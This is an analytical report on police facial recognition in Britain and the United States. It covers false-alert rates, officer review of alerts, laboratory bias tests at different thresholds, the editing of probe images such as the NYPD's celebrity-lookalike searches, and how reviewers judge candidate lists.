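In 2026 the system raised about one alert for every 1,700 faces, so the rate of false alerts was about 1,700 times as high per alert as per face. An officer reviewing an alert needs the rate per alert, though someone deciding whether to walk past the cameras may care more about the rate per face.

On a single day, the share of alerts that are false can be much higher than the share of scanned faces that trigger a false alert. At Cricklewood Broadway on 3 August, the system scanned 3,500 faces and raised six alerts, one of them false. That is 0.028 per cent of faces, well within the College's guide figure of 0.1 per cent, but 17 per cent of alerts. If the force had only just met the guide figure throughout the eight months, it would have had about 4,000 false alerts, and most of the alerts its officers reviewed would have been wrong.

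A deployment with a low false match rate per face scanned can still be of little use. Liang (2026) reports in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* that British Transport Police scanned more than 500,000 faces in a recent rail trial with only one false match, but made no arrests directly from facial recognition.

Big Brother Watch prefers to measure the share of alerts that are false. That share was once 90 per cent in South Wales, where 2,825 of 3,140 alerts were false. But the Metropolitan Police's share fell from 87.5 per cent in 2020 to 0.56 per cent in 2025, according to the South East Londoner.

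### Almost nobody rejects an alert

The deployment record lists "confirmed" and "unconfirmed" false alerts separately. The College uses "unconfirmed" for matches that an operator rejects from the pictures alone. The record lists zero unconfirmed false alerts from January to August 2026.

The force may apply the terms differently. The BBC reported that the system wrongly matched ten people in the year to September 2025. Officers did not stop four of them and spoke to the other six for less than five minutes each. They may have rejected those four matches after comparing the pictures, or lost the people in the crowd. Even if every false alert in the 2026 record were a rejection, officers would have rejected only 13 of 2,372 alerts. Three entries do not add up and leave another six alerts unclassified. If those were also rejections, the total would be 19 at most.

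This is very few for people comparing strangers' faces. The Sydney passport officers wrongly rejected 6 per cent of valid photographs. At that rate, London officers would have rejected about 140 correct alerts. It seems likely that London officers rarely reject an alert because of the pictures, and instead settle any doubts by talking to the person. That would be the presumption to intervene again, although it now leads to far fewer mistakes. They could instead be much better at the task than the Sydney officers, or have much clearer pictures, but this seems less likely.

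Chiswick told Reuters that officers had determined that all ten false alerts in the 2025 report were incorrect. This does not show that officers catch every error, because an alert is counted as false only when somebody decides that it is. The 2026 record contains 37 "unconfirmed" true alerts, where officers appear to have believed the match without establishing who the person was. If all 37 were wrong, about 2 per cent of alerts would be false, almost four times the number the force recorded.

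The record also doesn't show how many people on the watchlist the system missed. In Computer Weekly's *Police facial recognition trials show little evidence of benefits*, Yeung and Li make the same criticism of the early trials. The force replied that it had commissioned the National Physical Laboratory to do more testing because its early testing had been limited.

Officers' mistakes are also hard to examine afterwards. The College tells forces to delete false alerts as soon as possible, and within 31 days. Deletion protects people whom the system wrongly matched, but without the pictures nobody can judge whether a careful officer would have noticed that the faces differed.

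According to Computer Weekly, Fussey, Murray and the criminologist Amy Stevens told a House of Lords committee in 2021 that police should monitor officers' deference more closely by recording how often, and in what circumstances, people depart from a system's advice.

### Why careful review can look worse

Suppose two officers each review all 2,372 alerts, of which 13 are false. One accepts every alert. The other studies the pictures, catches nine of the false alerts and wrongly rejects one in every hundred correct ones, which would be an excellent result with unfamiliar faces.

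| | Accepts every alert | Studies the pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong people sent for a stop | 13 | 4 |
| Listed people wrongly let go | 0 | 24 |
| Decisions that are right | 99.5% | 98.8% |
| False alerts the force would record | 13 | 37 |

The careful officer spares nine innocent people a stop but makes more mistakes overall. This officer also makes the software look worse, because the College's definition of a false alert covers all 33 rejections, including the 24 that were wrong, as well as the four errors discovered in the street. A commander who wanted a low false alert rate would have no reason to encourage careful review.

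The careful officer's rejections are right in only nine of 33 cases. An officer who knew how reliable the alerts were and applied the "balance of probability" test from the London trials should therefore accept many matches that look doubtful. Only an obvious mismatch, such as a different sex or a large age gap, would outweigh the system's record.

Because most alerts are correct, people stopped by mistake, as Shaun Thompson was, may also find it harder to persuade an officer that the match is wrong.

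False alerts are also too rare for officers to learn much from them. An average London deployment produces about ten alerts, and there is one recorded false alert for every 18 deployments. An officer working one deployment a week would see a false alert about once every four months. In the laboratory, people missed mismatches even when they made up 10 per cent of the pairs. Mismatches are nearly 20 times rarer among London's alerts, so officers may well be less likely to notice them, though the records cannot show whether this is so.

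Officers now more often have to decide what to do about a correct match than whether a match is correct. More than a third of the alerts in the 2026 record ended in no action. At Tooting Broadway on 26 March, all 15 alerts were correct, but officers made two arrests and took no action in 12 cases. Some of these people may have been complying with court restrictions, like the man in Victoria. An officer who reads the watchlist entry before approaching someone may therefore prevent more unnecessary stops than one who spends the same time comparing facial features. But police may still need to stop some people to find out whether they are complying.

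### The 2023 laboratory test

In 2023, the National Physical Laboratory published its tests of NEC's NeoFace, the software that the Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police were using. The results depended heavily on the threshold. Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met Police use of facial recognition* gives the figures for the higher thresholds and reports that the laboratory used a watchlist filled out with 178,000 images.

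| Threshold | False matches | Differences between ethnic groups |
|---|---|---|
| 0.56 and 0.58 | More than at higher settings | The system wrongly matched black people more often |
| 0.60 to 0.62 | Eight | Not statistically significant |
| 0.64 and above | None | No false matches to compare |

The laboratory also measured how often the system recognised people who were on the list. MPs heard that this rate was highest for Asian women and lowest for black women, but that the differences were small.

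Computer Weekly reports that, at a threshold of 0.60, the system would falsely match one in 60,000 passers-by with a watchlist of 1,000 images and one in 6,000 with a watchlist of 10,000. If errors keep rising in proportion to the size of the watchlist, a list of 18,000 would produce one false match for about every 3,300 people. That would mean about 1,200 false alerts among the 4.0 million faces scanned in 2026, compared with the 13 the force recorded at a threshold of 0.64. Comparing laboratory results with street use is rough, but it suggests that the higher threshold removes far more errors than the officers do.

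### The dispute about bias

The Metropolitan Police says the test found no statistically significant bias at the settings the force uses. Fussey objected in 2025 to the claim that the test shows the system is free of bias. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of data and AI, had already told MPs that the test was "a snapshot of a single version of a single system".

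The small number of errors is a serious problem for the force's claim. Suppose a crowd contains two groups of equal size, and people in one group are twice as likely to be falsely matched. With only eight false matches, the difference would be statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level only if all eight fell in the same group. That would happen about one time in 25, so a test of this size would nearly always miss a doubled risk. With no false matches, as at 0.64, the test can show that errors are rare but not that everyone faces the same risk.

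The force's operational figures are also small. Eight of the ten people wrongly matched in the year to September 2025 were black. Big Brother Watch's *The Met Police’s use of live facial recognition branded “chilling” by campaigners* (2025) calls this "disturbing". The force replied that the sample was very small, that the imbalance was not statistically significant and that it would keep the matter under review.

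How likely the imbalance is to be due to chance depends on who walked past the cameras. If half of the passers-by were black, eight or more of ten false alerts would involve black people about one time in 18, compared with about one time in 2,400 if a quarter were black. The force sends its cameras to crime hotspots, so London's overall population is a poor basis for estimating the share of passers-by who were black.

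The makeup of the watchlist also affects who is falsely matched. Software tends to confuse people of the same race, so a black passer-by has more chances of a false match when the list includes many black people. A force could therefore have unequal rates of false alerts across racial groups even if the algorithm compares every pair of faces equally well.

The laboratory tested only the software, but the College says that a force's equality duties also cover the officer who makes the decision. Officers could reduce a racial imbalance by catching false matches of black people, or increase it by accepting them more readily. London had six stops after false alerts in a year, which is far too few to show which effect officers have.

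### Other forces and new rules

Other forces also report very few errors. Sussex Police scanned 180,000 faces and reported that all 61 alerts were correct, according to Biometric Update's *London police says facial recognition contributed to murder rate drop*. Greater Manchester Police's *Live Facial Recognition Register of Deployments* shows that officers confirmed all 14 alerts in Manchester city centre on 19 December 2025. Both alert counts are small. Even if one alert in 25 were false, a force would have about a one in 12 chance of seeing 61 correct alerts in a row.

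Arrest totals can also mislead, because officers at a deployment arrest people for reasons unrelated to the cameras. Surrey Police's *Surrey register of deployments* lists arrests that followed an alert separately from those that did not, which makes the effect of the alerts easier to see.

London's results may not apply to forces with different software or settings. Essex Police paused its live deployments after identifying possible problems with accuracy and bias, according to *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator. NPL (2026), the laboratory that tested NeoFace, has since evaluated another live system, Corsight's Apollo 4.

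The ICO audited five forces and found they needed better senior oversight, record-keeping and staff training, as Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts* reports. Live facial recognition did better in the audits than retrospective searches. The forces accepted all 107 of the ICO's recommendations at least in part, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight for staff*.

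In May 2026 the government confirmed in the King's Speech that it would add a legal framework for police facial recognition to the Police Reform Bill, including an independent regulator. The regulator could require forces to record every rejected alert and the reason for it, without treating each rejection as evidence that the software performed badly.

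## Choosing and editing the probe image

Police choose where to place and point the camera in a live deployment, but for a retrospective search they use whatever images exist, such as footage from a shop's CCTV or a witness's phone. An investigator with several minutes of footage has to pick a frame, judge whether the face is clear enough to search, and decide whether to edit the image first. These choices affect which faces the software returns, so a reviewer who compares the candidates later can't easily undo a bad choice.

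The best frame is usually the one with the largest, sharpest and most frontal view of the face, even if it shows nothing of the crime. In its guidance on searching passport and immigration photographs, the Home Office (2026) tells its officers to meet the specifications for image quality "as far as possible", and allows them to send a small number of related frames. Sending several helps if the person turns towards the camera in one of them. But if the same person ranks first in every search, this is weaker evidence than it seems, because the frames share the same camera, lighting and perhaps clothing, such as a hat.

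### What a poor picture does to a search

A face that fills a square 224 pixels wide contains about 50,000 pixels. At 28 pixels wide, it contains fewer than 800. Blur mixes neighbouring pixels, and compression removes fine detail. A turned head hides part of the face and changes the apparent distances between features, while sunglasses or a mask cover some features. Grother, who has tested facial recognition for the US standards institute NIST, lists cropping, blur, pose and exposure as causes of missed matches.

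Bhatta, Pangelinan and colleagues (2023) showed in *Impact of Blur and Resolution on Demographic Disparities in 1-to-Many Facial Identification* that a poor picture can also make the software rank the wrong person first. They took each person's most recent photograph from a large collection, blurred or shrank it, and searched for older photographs of the same person. One algorithm ranked someone else first for more than 1 per cent of the women at the heaviest blur, and for more than 10 per cent when the probe was only 28 pixels wide. Error rates differed much more between women and men than between black and white people.

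Blur and low resolution lowered the score of the right person but hardly changed the scores of strangers. Suppose the right man scores 0.80 with a clear picture and the most similar stranger scores 0.45. If blur reduces the right man's score to 0.43, the stranger ranks first, even though he looks no more like the suspect than before.

These searches were easier than real ones, because the researchers had already aligned the faces and the right person was always in the gallery. King (2023) searched for his own face in a gallery that did not include him. The software still returned ten people each time, with top scores of 0.34 and 0.37 on a scale where a score above 0.7 suggests a likely match. If the probe is clear, a reviewer can take such low scores as a sign that the person is probably missing from the gallery. Low scores are less useful as a sign when the probe is blurred, because the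 right person might score just as low.

People can also misjudge how good a picture is. *Impact of Sunglasses on One-to-Many Facial Identification Accuracy* (2024) found that adding sunglasses to a clear photograph reduced accuracy about as much as noticeable blur, although the picture could still look good to a viewer. When the photograph had both sunglasses and blur, one algorithm ranked the wrong person first in 4.5 per cent of searches for white women.

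Police can deal with some of these problems by taking more custody photographs instead of altering the probe. *Facial Recognition – Art or Science?*, a white paper from Vigilant Solutions, which sells facial recognition tools to police, recommends photographing both sides of a person's head as well as the front. If a suspect was filmed from the side, a reviewer can then compare the ears, scars and marks.

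### Lookalikes and borrowed features

In April 2017 a shop camera in New York filmed someone apparently stealing beer. The face was pixelated and partly hidden, and a search returned no useful matches. A detective thought the suspect looked like the actor Woody Harrelson, so detectives found a clear photograph of Harrelson online and searched with it instead. They picked someone from the results who they thought resembled the suspect, and officers later made an arrest for petty theft.

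Clare Garvie, then at Georgetown University's Center on Privacy and Technology, told the US Congress that this search was a "particularly egregious" example of police using bad data (*Statement of Clare Garvie*, 2019). She had just published the report "Garbage In, Garbage Out". According to FOX 5 NY's *NYPD defends how it uses facial-recognition tech*, she had waited more than two years before litigation forced the New York City Police Department (NYPD) to hand over 3,700 pages on how it edited photographs. Most of her evidence about New York came from the department's own documents and from a talk one of its detectives gave in September 2018.

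| What detectives did | Evidence for it |
|---|---|
| Searched with a celebrity's photograph | The detective's talk, which covered the Harrelson search |
| Replaced an open mouth with a closed one | A police slide called "Removal of Facial Expression"; detectives had searched Google for "Black Male Model" and pasted in the lips they found |
| Replaced closed or averted eyes | A trade magazine article; the detective also described a search that gave a possible match only after the edit |
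| Copied half a face to make the other half | A police presentation on partial faces |
| Combined photographs of two people into a "virtual probe" | Police presentations |
| Used a blur effect on an overexposed face, or a cloning tool to make a cheek and chin | Police presentations |
| Turned a face forwards with 3D software, which estimated the hidden parts partly from an average face | Software user guides and a police sample case |

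The police themselves wrote most of these documents, which makes them strong evidence that the unit used the techniques but much weaker evidence of how often. The department recorded 2,878 arrests after facial recognition matches between October 2011 and April 2017, but its figures did not show how many involved an edited picture.

The NYPD did not dispute the facts in the report and said it was reviewing its procedures, according to Security Sales & Integration's *NYPD Used Celebrity Lookalikes to Alter Facial Recognition Results, Researchers Say*. The department also told FOX 5 NY that facial recognition had produced leads that helped it identify murderers, rapists, burglars and missing people. Those leads are a reason to use the technology, but they don't show that searching with an actor's face helped.

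Even a perfect algorithm would have searched for Harrelson's face rather than the suspect's. The only link between the two was a detective's impression that they looked alike, based on a picture too poor to search. Two people can also resemble the same actor, one in the jaw and the other in the eyes, and look little like each other.

### Searching with a sketch

Garvie found that at least half a dozen American police departments allowed searches with artists' sketches or computer-generated faces based on a witness's description. A brochure from the sheriff's office in Maricopa County, Arizona, listed "police artist renderings" among the pictures officers could use. A presentation about the system in Washington County, Oregon, included a sketch search as a real example.

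Sketches have performed poorly as probe images in tests. In 2013, Klum and colleagues used them to search a gallery of 10,000 images with a commercial algorithm that returned the 200 most similar faces. The right person was among them for 4.1 per cent of hand-drawn sketches and 6.7 per cent of computer-generated ones. Picking 200 faces at random would find the right person 2 per cent of the time, so the hand-drawn sketches did about twice as well as chance.

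NIST got better results in 2014 but still concluded that sketch searches mostly fail. In a gallery of 640,000 photographs, the best algorithm left the right person out of the top 50 for 73 per cent of sketches. The artist had drawn these while looking at the person's photograph, whereas a police artist has to rely on a witness's memory.

Researchers have since trained software specifically for sketches. *CLIP4Sketch* (2024) reports that training on artificial sketches of 27,000 identities improved matching, but still describes the task as difficult. A police force would need to test such software on sketches from real witnesses, using cases where officers later identified the suspect.

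When the probe image is a sketch, the artist has to draw the suspect's jaw whether or not the witness remembers it. Even with better software, a reviewer who compares a candidate with the sketch can't tell whether the jaw comes from the witness's memory or the artist's imagination, and has no photograph of the suspect to check.

### Why an invented feature can raise a score

Cropping removes the background, rotating a tilted picture levels the eyes, and a modest change in brightness can make an underexposed face easier to see. None of these edits adds facial detail that the camera did not record, but replacing a mouth or filling in a hidden cheek does.

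The software makes a single template from the whole face and cannot distinguish real features from added ones. Suppose a scarf hides a robber's mouth, and two men in the gallery, one with thin lips and one with fuller lips, match the visible half of his face equally well. If a detective pastes in a thin-lipped mouth from the internet, the thin-lipped man's score rises and he comes first. A fuller mouth would have put the other man first. The search appears to favour one man, even though the police have learned nothing about the robber from the edit.

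Editing may also raise the scores of many people, including people who have nothing to do with the crime. Custody photographs usually show a person facing the camera with open eyes and a closed mouth, so a detective who gives the probe those features may make it look more like custody photographs in general.

A reviewer who sees only the edited picture may count a feature that was added in editing as evidence. For example, the candidate's mouth may seem to match the suspect's when it actually matches one that a detective copied from a model's photo online. The search returned the candidate partly because of that mouth, so the resemblance comes from the edit and doesn't help identify the suspect.

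The standards body ASTM's *Standard Practice for Image Processing to Improve Automated Facial Recognition Search Performance* (2024) therefore requires reviewers to compare candidates with the original, unedited image. This removes the invented mouth from the comparison, but the edit may already have pushed the right person off the candidate list. A reviewer who has seen the edited face may also find it hard to forget, so it would be better to show the reviewer only the original.

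### Sharpening with generative AI

Generative AI can turn a small, blurred face into a sharp one by adding detail learned from pictures of other people. The result can look much more convincing than a pasted mouth. In NIST's *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence tools for Image Processing for Facial Recognition* (2026), a search with an original CCTV image returned the right person's custody photograph, though with a low score. Sharpening changed the shape of the mouth and added detail around the eyes, and the search no longer returned the right person. This is only one example, and according to the same document, sharpening may sometimes bring the right person onto the list.

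*HDRFace* (2026), a paper by developers of one of these tools, acknowledges that when a picture has lost the details that identify a person, the true face is ambiguous even for a strong model, and the software may invent the corners of the eyes or the alignment of the teeth. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) found in *Personalized Face Super-Resolution with Identity Decoupling and Fitting* that these identifying details are often largely gone when a face needs to be enlarged more than eightfold. Their method masks the unreliable face and rebuilds it using other images, including clear ones of the same person. Detectives who had a clear photograph they knew to be of the suspect would not need to enlarge the bad one. If they used a photograph of someone they merely suspected, the software would add that person's features to the evidence.

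Sharper pictures don't necessarily help recognition. *Robust Face Super-Resolution and Recognition Through Multi-Feature Aggregation in Diffusion Models* (2026) warns that an image can score better on the usual quality measures while distorting the person's identity. It reports that its method outperformed competing ones on both quality and recognition, so the two can improve together.

The most useful figures come from *Does Head Pose Correction Improve Biometric Facial Recognition?* (Norman and Farid, 2025). Norman and Farid began with 491,414 web photographs of 10,575 people, mostly celebrities. For each test, they took a source photograph of one person and made a line-up of another photograph of that person and five similar faces. The software succeeded if it ranked the right person first. They then altered the faces in the line-ups and repeated the tests with two algorithms.

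| Treatment of the line-up | ArcFace correct | FaceNet correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.5% | 73.0% |
| 3D reconstruction | 43.4% | 25.0% |
| 3D reconstruction, then sharpening | 56.6% | 46.4% |
| Turning the face forwards | 80.4% | 58.7% |
| Turning the face forwards, then sharpening | 77.8% | 68.7% |
| The same, but only for line-ups selected as likely or known failures | 92.8% | 84.4% |

Every treatment made both algorithms worse when the researchers applied it to all the line-ups. The more promising result in the last row, 84.4 per cent for FaceNet, depends on already knowing which searches have failed, and police don't have that information.

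Norman and Farid attribute ArcFace's 92.8 per cent to a second program that predicted failures. But their counts suggest that this figure, too, depends on knowing exactly which line-ups failed. ArcFace failed on 30,535 line-ups, and treating all of them corrected 9,749. That would raise its score by about 3.4 percentage points, almost exactly the reported gain. When they tested the prediction program on 48,965 cases, it flagged 3,470. Treating these corrected 221 and spoiled 31, for a net gain of about 0.4 points.

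These tests are an imperfect guide to police searches. The researchers altered the line-up instead of the source photograph, whereas a detective alters the probe and leaves the gallery unchanged. Web photographs of celebrities also have different faults from CCTV images. But the tests do show that an edit can make some searches succeed and others fail, so a few successes are poor evidence that the edit works.

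### Whether "only a lead" is a good defence

Investigators have a reasonable case for editing. If the original picture returns nothing useful, they may otherwise have to abandon the search, perhaps in a murder or rape case with no other suspect. The NYPD described a match as "merely a lead" when it announced its facial recognition policy. On this view, a wrong lead wastes some time, and further investigation will clear an innocent person.

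This argument depends on how often editing produces correct leads and how often later checks rule out the wrong ones. Suppose detectives edit 100 unsuccessful probes and get ten correct leads and 30 wrong ones. If later checks rule out nine in ten of the wrong leads, three innocent people remain under suspicion. If they rule out only half, 15 remain, more than the number of offenders found. Garvie told Congress that police sometimes made arrests without first using traditional identification procedures.

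Of 3,817 possible matches up to April 2017, the NYPD recorded five as misidentifications. That total includes only mistakes that someone discovered, and the figures don't separate edited pictures from untouched ones. The department could have tested its editing methods on old cases where fingerprints or DNA had since established who the offender was, by searching with both the original and the edited picture and checking which ranked the offender higher.

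Without such a test, the defence that a match is only a lead is strongest for cropping and adjusting brightness, which add no false features. It may also justify searching with a sharpened image if the reviewer compares the candidates with the original. It is much weaker for searching with a photo of a celebrity lookalike, because the original picture was already too poor for a useful search and may be too poor to rule anyone out.

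### What the rules now allow

New York's current rules forbid most of the practices Garvie described. NYPD's *Facial Recognition* (2026) permits only minimal changes to brightness, cropping and rotation, and prohibits changes that affect "biometric identifiers". Rotation must mean straightening the picture, since turning the head with 3D software would invent part of the face. The department's patrol guide, NYPD's *Facial Recognition Technology*, defines a probe image as an image of an unidentified person, which rules out using a photograph of a known lookalike, such as Woody Harrelson.

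Under the policy, a trained facial recognition investigator picks the probe from the pictures a detective submits. The investigator decides what counts as good enough, and if no picture qualifies, the detective can send others. Bhatta and colleagues suggest making this decision more consistent by measuring how well a force's own software performs on blurred and low-resolution images and using the results to set minimum standards.

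ASTM allows more editing than New York does. In its standard, it warns that processing all or part of a poor image may help or harm a search, and that some images can't be made usable. NIST advises "extreme caution" with generative tools. In 2019 American departments differed widely on searching with sketches. The Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department told users to search with a photograph of a real person, while the sheriff's office in Pinellas County, Florida, allowed sketches even though it doubted they would work.

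### Search, edit or reject

Before searching, an investigator can check whether the image is clear enough to rule people out. If it could show almost any man of the right age and build, a reviewer will have no good reason to reject the software's suggested matches.

| The picture | What to do |
|---|---|
| A clear face, roughly frontal | Search without editing |
| A dark or tilted picture, or one with several people | Adjust the brightness, straighten or crop it, then search |
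| A small or blurred face with some distinct features | Search with the original first; try a processed copy only if the rules allow it |
| Closed eyes, or part of the face hidden | Look for a better frame; otherwise search with what is visible, or reject it |
| A face too poor to rule anyone out | Reject it and look for other evidence |
| A lookalike | Reject it |
| A sketch | Reject it unless the force has shown that its software works on witness sketches |

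A picture rejected as a probe image may still help the investigation by showing a jacket, a tattoo or the time the suspect left the shop.

If the investigator edits the picture, the case file should contain the original, every version the investigator searched with, and the candidates each version returned. It should also record the software and settings. ASTM requires notes and an audit trail, and Norman and Farid argue that courts need to know whether an algorithm altered an image and why.

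Unsuccessful searches belong in the file too. Suppose each edit has a 5 per cent chance of returning a convincing match to the wrong person. An investigator who tries ten edits has about a 40 per cent chance of getting at least one such match, if the results are independent. A reviewer who sees only the last search will think the match is much stronger than it is.

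## Reading the candidate list

An officer reviewing a live alert judges one proposed match, while a retrospective search can return a list of candidates. That list can be full even when the right person isn't on it, so the reviewer has to decide whether any of the candidates match and, if so, which one.

A larger gallery is more likely to include the right person, but it also contains closer lookalikes. Suppose a careful reviewer would mistake one in every million strangers' photographs for the suspect. The 450,000 custody photographs that South Wales Police searched in 2017 would have about a one in three chance of including such a photograph. The Police National Database, which holds about 19 million custody photographs from forces across the UK, would include about 19 such photographs. The software would probably put them near the top of the list.

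### Eight faces from a million passports

The best evidence of how well people read these lists comes from an Australian study, *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*. Researchers used commercial software to search more than a million passport photographs for faces resembling a passport applicant. They showed participants the applicant's new photograph and eight candidates in random order. Half of the lists included an older photograph of the applicant, and the rest contained only strangers. Participants could pick a face or answer that the applicant was not there.

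Students correctly judged 45 per cent of the lists for applicants in their forties and 39 per cent for children. The researchers then tested passport staff and a second group of untrained people, giving everyone 18 seconds per list.

| Group | People tested | Lists judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Students and members of the public | 48 | 47.6% |
| Passport reviewers | 24 | 48.1% |
| Specialist facial examiners | 7 | 69.1% |

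The reviewers normally checked about 60 lists a day. They would have scored slightly higher by answering "not there" every time, which was correct for half the lists, but they would have missed every match. Individual passport staff scored between 20 and 85 per cent, and those with longer service did no better.

The examiners did better because they picked the wrong face less often. When the applicant was on the list, they wrongly answered "not there" about as often as everyone else. A police force that employed people like them would send detectives fewer wrong leads but might overlook just as many offenders. The 69 per cent is a rough estimate because there were only seven examiners.

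In an older experiment by Bruce and colleagues, people looked for a face among ten others and were wrong about 30 per cent of the time. But those photographs were taken only minutes apart, while the adult passport photographs were taken nearly ten years apart on average. Ageing helps explain why participants overlooked the applicant, but not why they so often picked a stranger when the applicant was absent. The researchers suspect that software searching a million passports finds closer lookalikes than a person can find in a small collection.

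Participants also did slightly better with non-white applicants (52 per cent) than with white ones (48 per cent). About three-quarters of Australian passport holders are white, so the software had many more white faces to choose lookalikes from. This fits the researchers' explanation, but they had not planned the comparison, and the difference may have another cause.

The researchers suggest halving the software's accuracy in official tests to estimate how well it performs with a human reviewer. In an American government test, the same software put the right person among the top eight in about 90 per cent of searches, so the rule would give about 45 per cent. The rule is crude because the participants' average also includes lists without the applicant. Police reviewers usually have much longer than 18 seconds, but they work with CCTV images far worse than passport photographs.

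*Improving face identification with specialist teams* and *Selecting police super-recognisers* have since used similar list tests to study how employers might choose staff. A list of eight faces in random order can show who is good at the task, but not whether reviewers favour the software's top-ranked candidate or become careless by the hundredth face.

### What South Wales Police counted as a match

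South Wales Police added retrospective searches to the work of an existing identification unit. Davies and colleagues watched the unit between 2017 and 2018. An NEC engineer had trained the operators for about two hours and told them to expect 100 candidates from each search, but the system returned 200. Theft accounted for 71 per cent of the requests.

One member of the unit handled the searches each day, and a request typically took about an hour. The operator used a memory stick to transfer the probe image to a laptop. If the software could use the image, the operator compared it side by side with possible matches, looking at the hairline, nose, eyes, ears, jaw, scars and tattoos. An operator who was still unsure looked up where the candidate lived and what offences they had committed.

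An operator who accepted a doubtful face because the man lived near the crime could lead the detective to count his address twice.

The unit recorded each request under one of four codes.

| Code | What it meant | Old algorithm, July to October 2017 | New algorithm, October 2017 to March 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AFR1 | The operator believed a candidate was the right person and told the investigating officer | 107 (17%) | 333 (22%) |
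| AFR2 | The operator accepted none of the candidates | 95 (16%) | 136 (9%) |
| AFR3 | The software could not use the image, but the unit circulated it to officers | 337 (55%) | 916 (60%) |
| AFR4 | The image was too poor to search or circulate | 73 (12%) | 128 (8%) |
| All requests | | 612 | 1,524 |

The codes for the new algorithm do not account for 11 requests. About two-thirds of requests under either algorithm produced no candidate list, often because officers had photographed a CCTV screen with a phone instead of obtaining the footage.

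When the software returned a list, operators accepted a candidate in 53 per cent of cases with the old algorithm and 71 per cent with the new one. Davies and colleagues give 51 and 73 per cent, which don't follow from their own counts. A "match" means that an operator believed the two pictures showed the same person. The unit could record a match without anyone checking the person's identity, and it did not always hear what happened afterwards.

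The increase has several possible explanations. The new algorithm, helped by better probe images, may have put the right person on the list more often, as Davies and colleagues suggest. It also seemed to require higher-quality images, so the ones it accepted may have been easier to compare. Operators also trusted it more, which could have made them more willing to accept its candidates as matches.

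The evaluation reports that the police had charged more than 100 people by April 2018 after using the system. It also reports that more than 350 of 675 possible matches had led to "charging decisions" by May. The larger figure may include decisions not to charge, and readers cannot work out from either figure how many of the matches were wrong.

Some operators checked their judgement in an unreliable way. With the old algorithm, they began with a low threshold, found a face that looked possible, then raised the threshold and searched again. If the same face came back, they became more confident. But the software was comparing the same two pictures and giving them the same score, so the repeat match was not new evidence. A face that scored 0.62 would appear at thresholds of 0.55, 0.58 and 0.60, and an operator might count this as three confirmations. After the algorithm changed, operators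 usually began at about 0.70 and lowered the threshold if they found nobody.

From mid-February 2018 the unit also recorded where on the list each accepted candidate had appeared. The software had ranked 60 per cent of them first and 90 per cent in the top ten. Davies and colleagues suggest that an operator short of time could find nine in ten possible matches by looking at only the first ten faces. But the figures cover only accepted matches, and operators may have looked less carefully at the faces further down or trusted the top ones too readily. To find out where the right person usually appears, the force would need cases in which other evidence had established who the person was.

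### Testing the national database

Police now run most of these searches on a much larger gallery. Wilding (2026), in *The rise of facial recognition policing*, reports that searches of the Police National Database grew from 3,360 in 2014 to 85,000 in 2022, the year after the database received a better algorithm. Forces now make about 25,000 a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). The algorithm comes from Cognitec, which also supplied an earlier version for the Australian experiment.

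The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies*, which the government published in December 2025, tested this algorithm with photographs of 401 volunteers, most from acting agencies and the rest police cadets. The laboratory searched a gallery of about 180,000 images, nearly all custody photographs, with equal numbers of Asian, black and white men and women. When the gallery included the volunteer and there was no threshold, the software ranked the volunteer first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches.

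The faces in these photographs were in focus and the eyes were visible, so a search from CCTV would often do worse. The laboratory also searched for volunteers whose photographs it had left out of the gallery, so any candidate returned was wrong. The table gives the percentage of searches that returned the right person when that person was in the gallery, then the percentage that returned at least one stranger when the person was not.

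| | Threshold 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Returned the right person** | 99.8 | 99.5 | 99.0 | 97.4 | 91.9 |
| **Returned a stranger, all searches** | 32.6 | 13.1 | 2.7 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Asian women | 48.0 | 20.9 | 3.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Asian men | 38.6 | 15.8 | 5.3 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Black women | 71.6 | 38.5 | 9.9 | 1.2 | 0.0 |
| Black men | 26.8 | 6.2 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
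| White women | 14.9 | 3.2 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| White men | 8.4 | 1.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

At a threshold of 0.80, searches for black women returned a stranger almost 100 times as often as searches for white women. That ratio is imprecise because white women had hardly any false positives. At 0.70, the rate for black women was only about five times as high, but far more searches returned a stranger, and the gap between the two groups' rates grew to 57 percentage points. Lowering the threshold can therefore reduce the ratio while exposing many more people to a false match.

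The highest threshold, 0.90, removed the false positives but introduced a different inequality. The software found 98 per cent of the Asian volunteers in the gallery, 91 per cent of the white volunteers and 87 per cent of the black volunteers, so a force using that setting would miss black suspects more often.

A false positive mostly affects the person whose photograph the search returns, not the person in the probe image. These two people usually belong to the same demographic group, so who ends up on the lists also depends on whom the police search for. The laboratory estimated the results at a threshold of 0.70, assuming the people in the probe images had the same mix of sex and ethnicity as people arrested in England and Wales. White men would make up 69 per cent of the people searched for but only 29 per cent of the wrong faces ranked first. For Asian men the shares would be 7 and 27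 per cent, and for black women 1 and 9 per cent.

These estimates assume a gallery with equal numbers from each group, and the national database probably isn't balanced that way. The database also has about 100 times as many photographs as the test gallery, so searches at the same threshold should return the wrong people more often.

### The dispute over the threshold

Police chiefs knew about the bias more than a year before the public did. Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* reports, from internal documents, that they received the laboratory's findings in September 2024. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates policy between forces, ordered a higher threshold to reduce the bias. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed the change the following month. But Biometric Update's *UK police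 don't know how much retrospective facial recognition helps*, an account of an official inspection, dates both the announcement and the reversal to November.

While the higher threshold applied, the share of searches returning a potential match fell from 56 to 14 per cent. Police forces complained that "a once effective tactic" now gave results "of limited benefit". Their complaint has some merit if many of the missing candidates were offenders, because victims of serious crimes might have lost the only lead in their cases.

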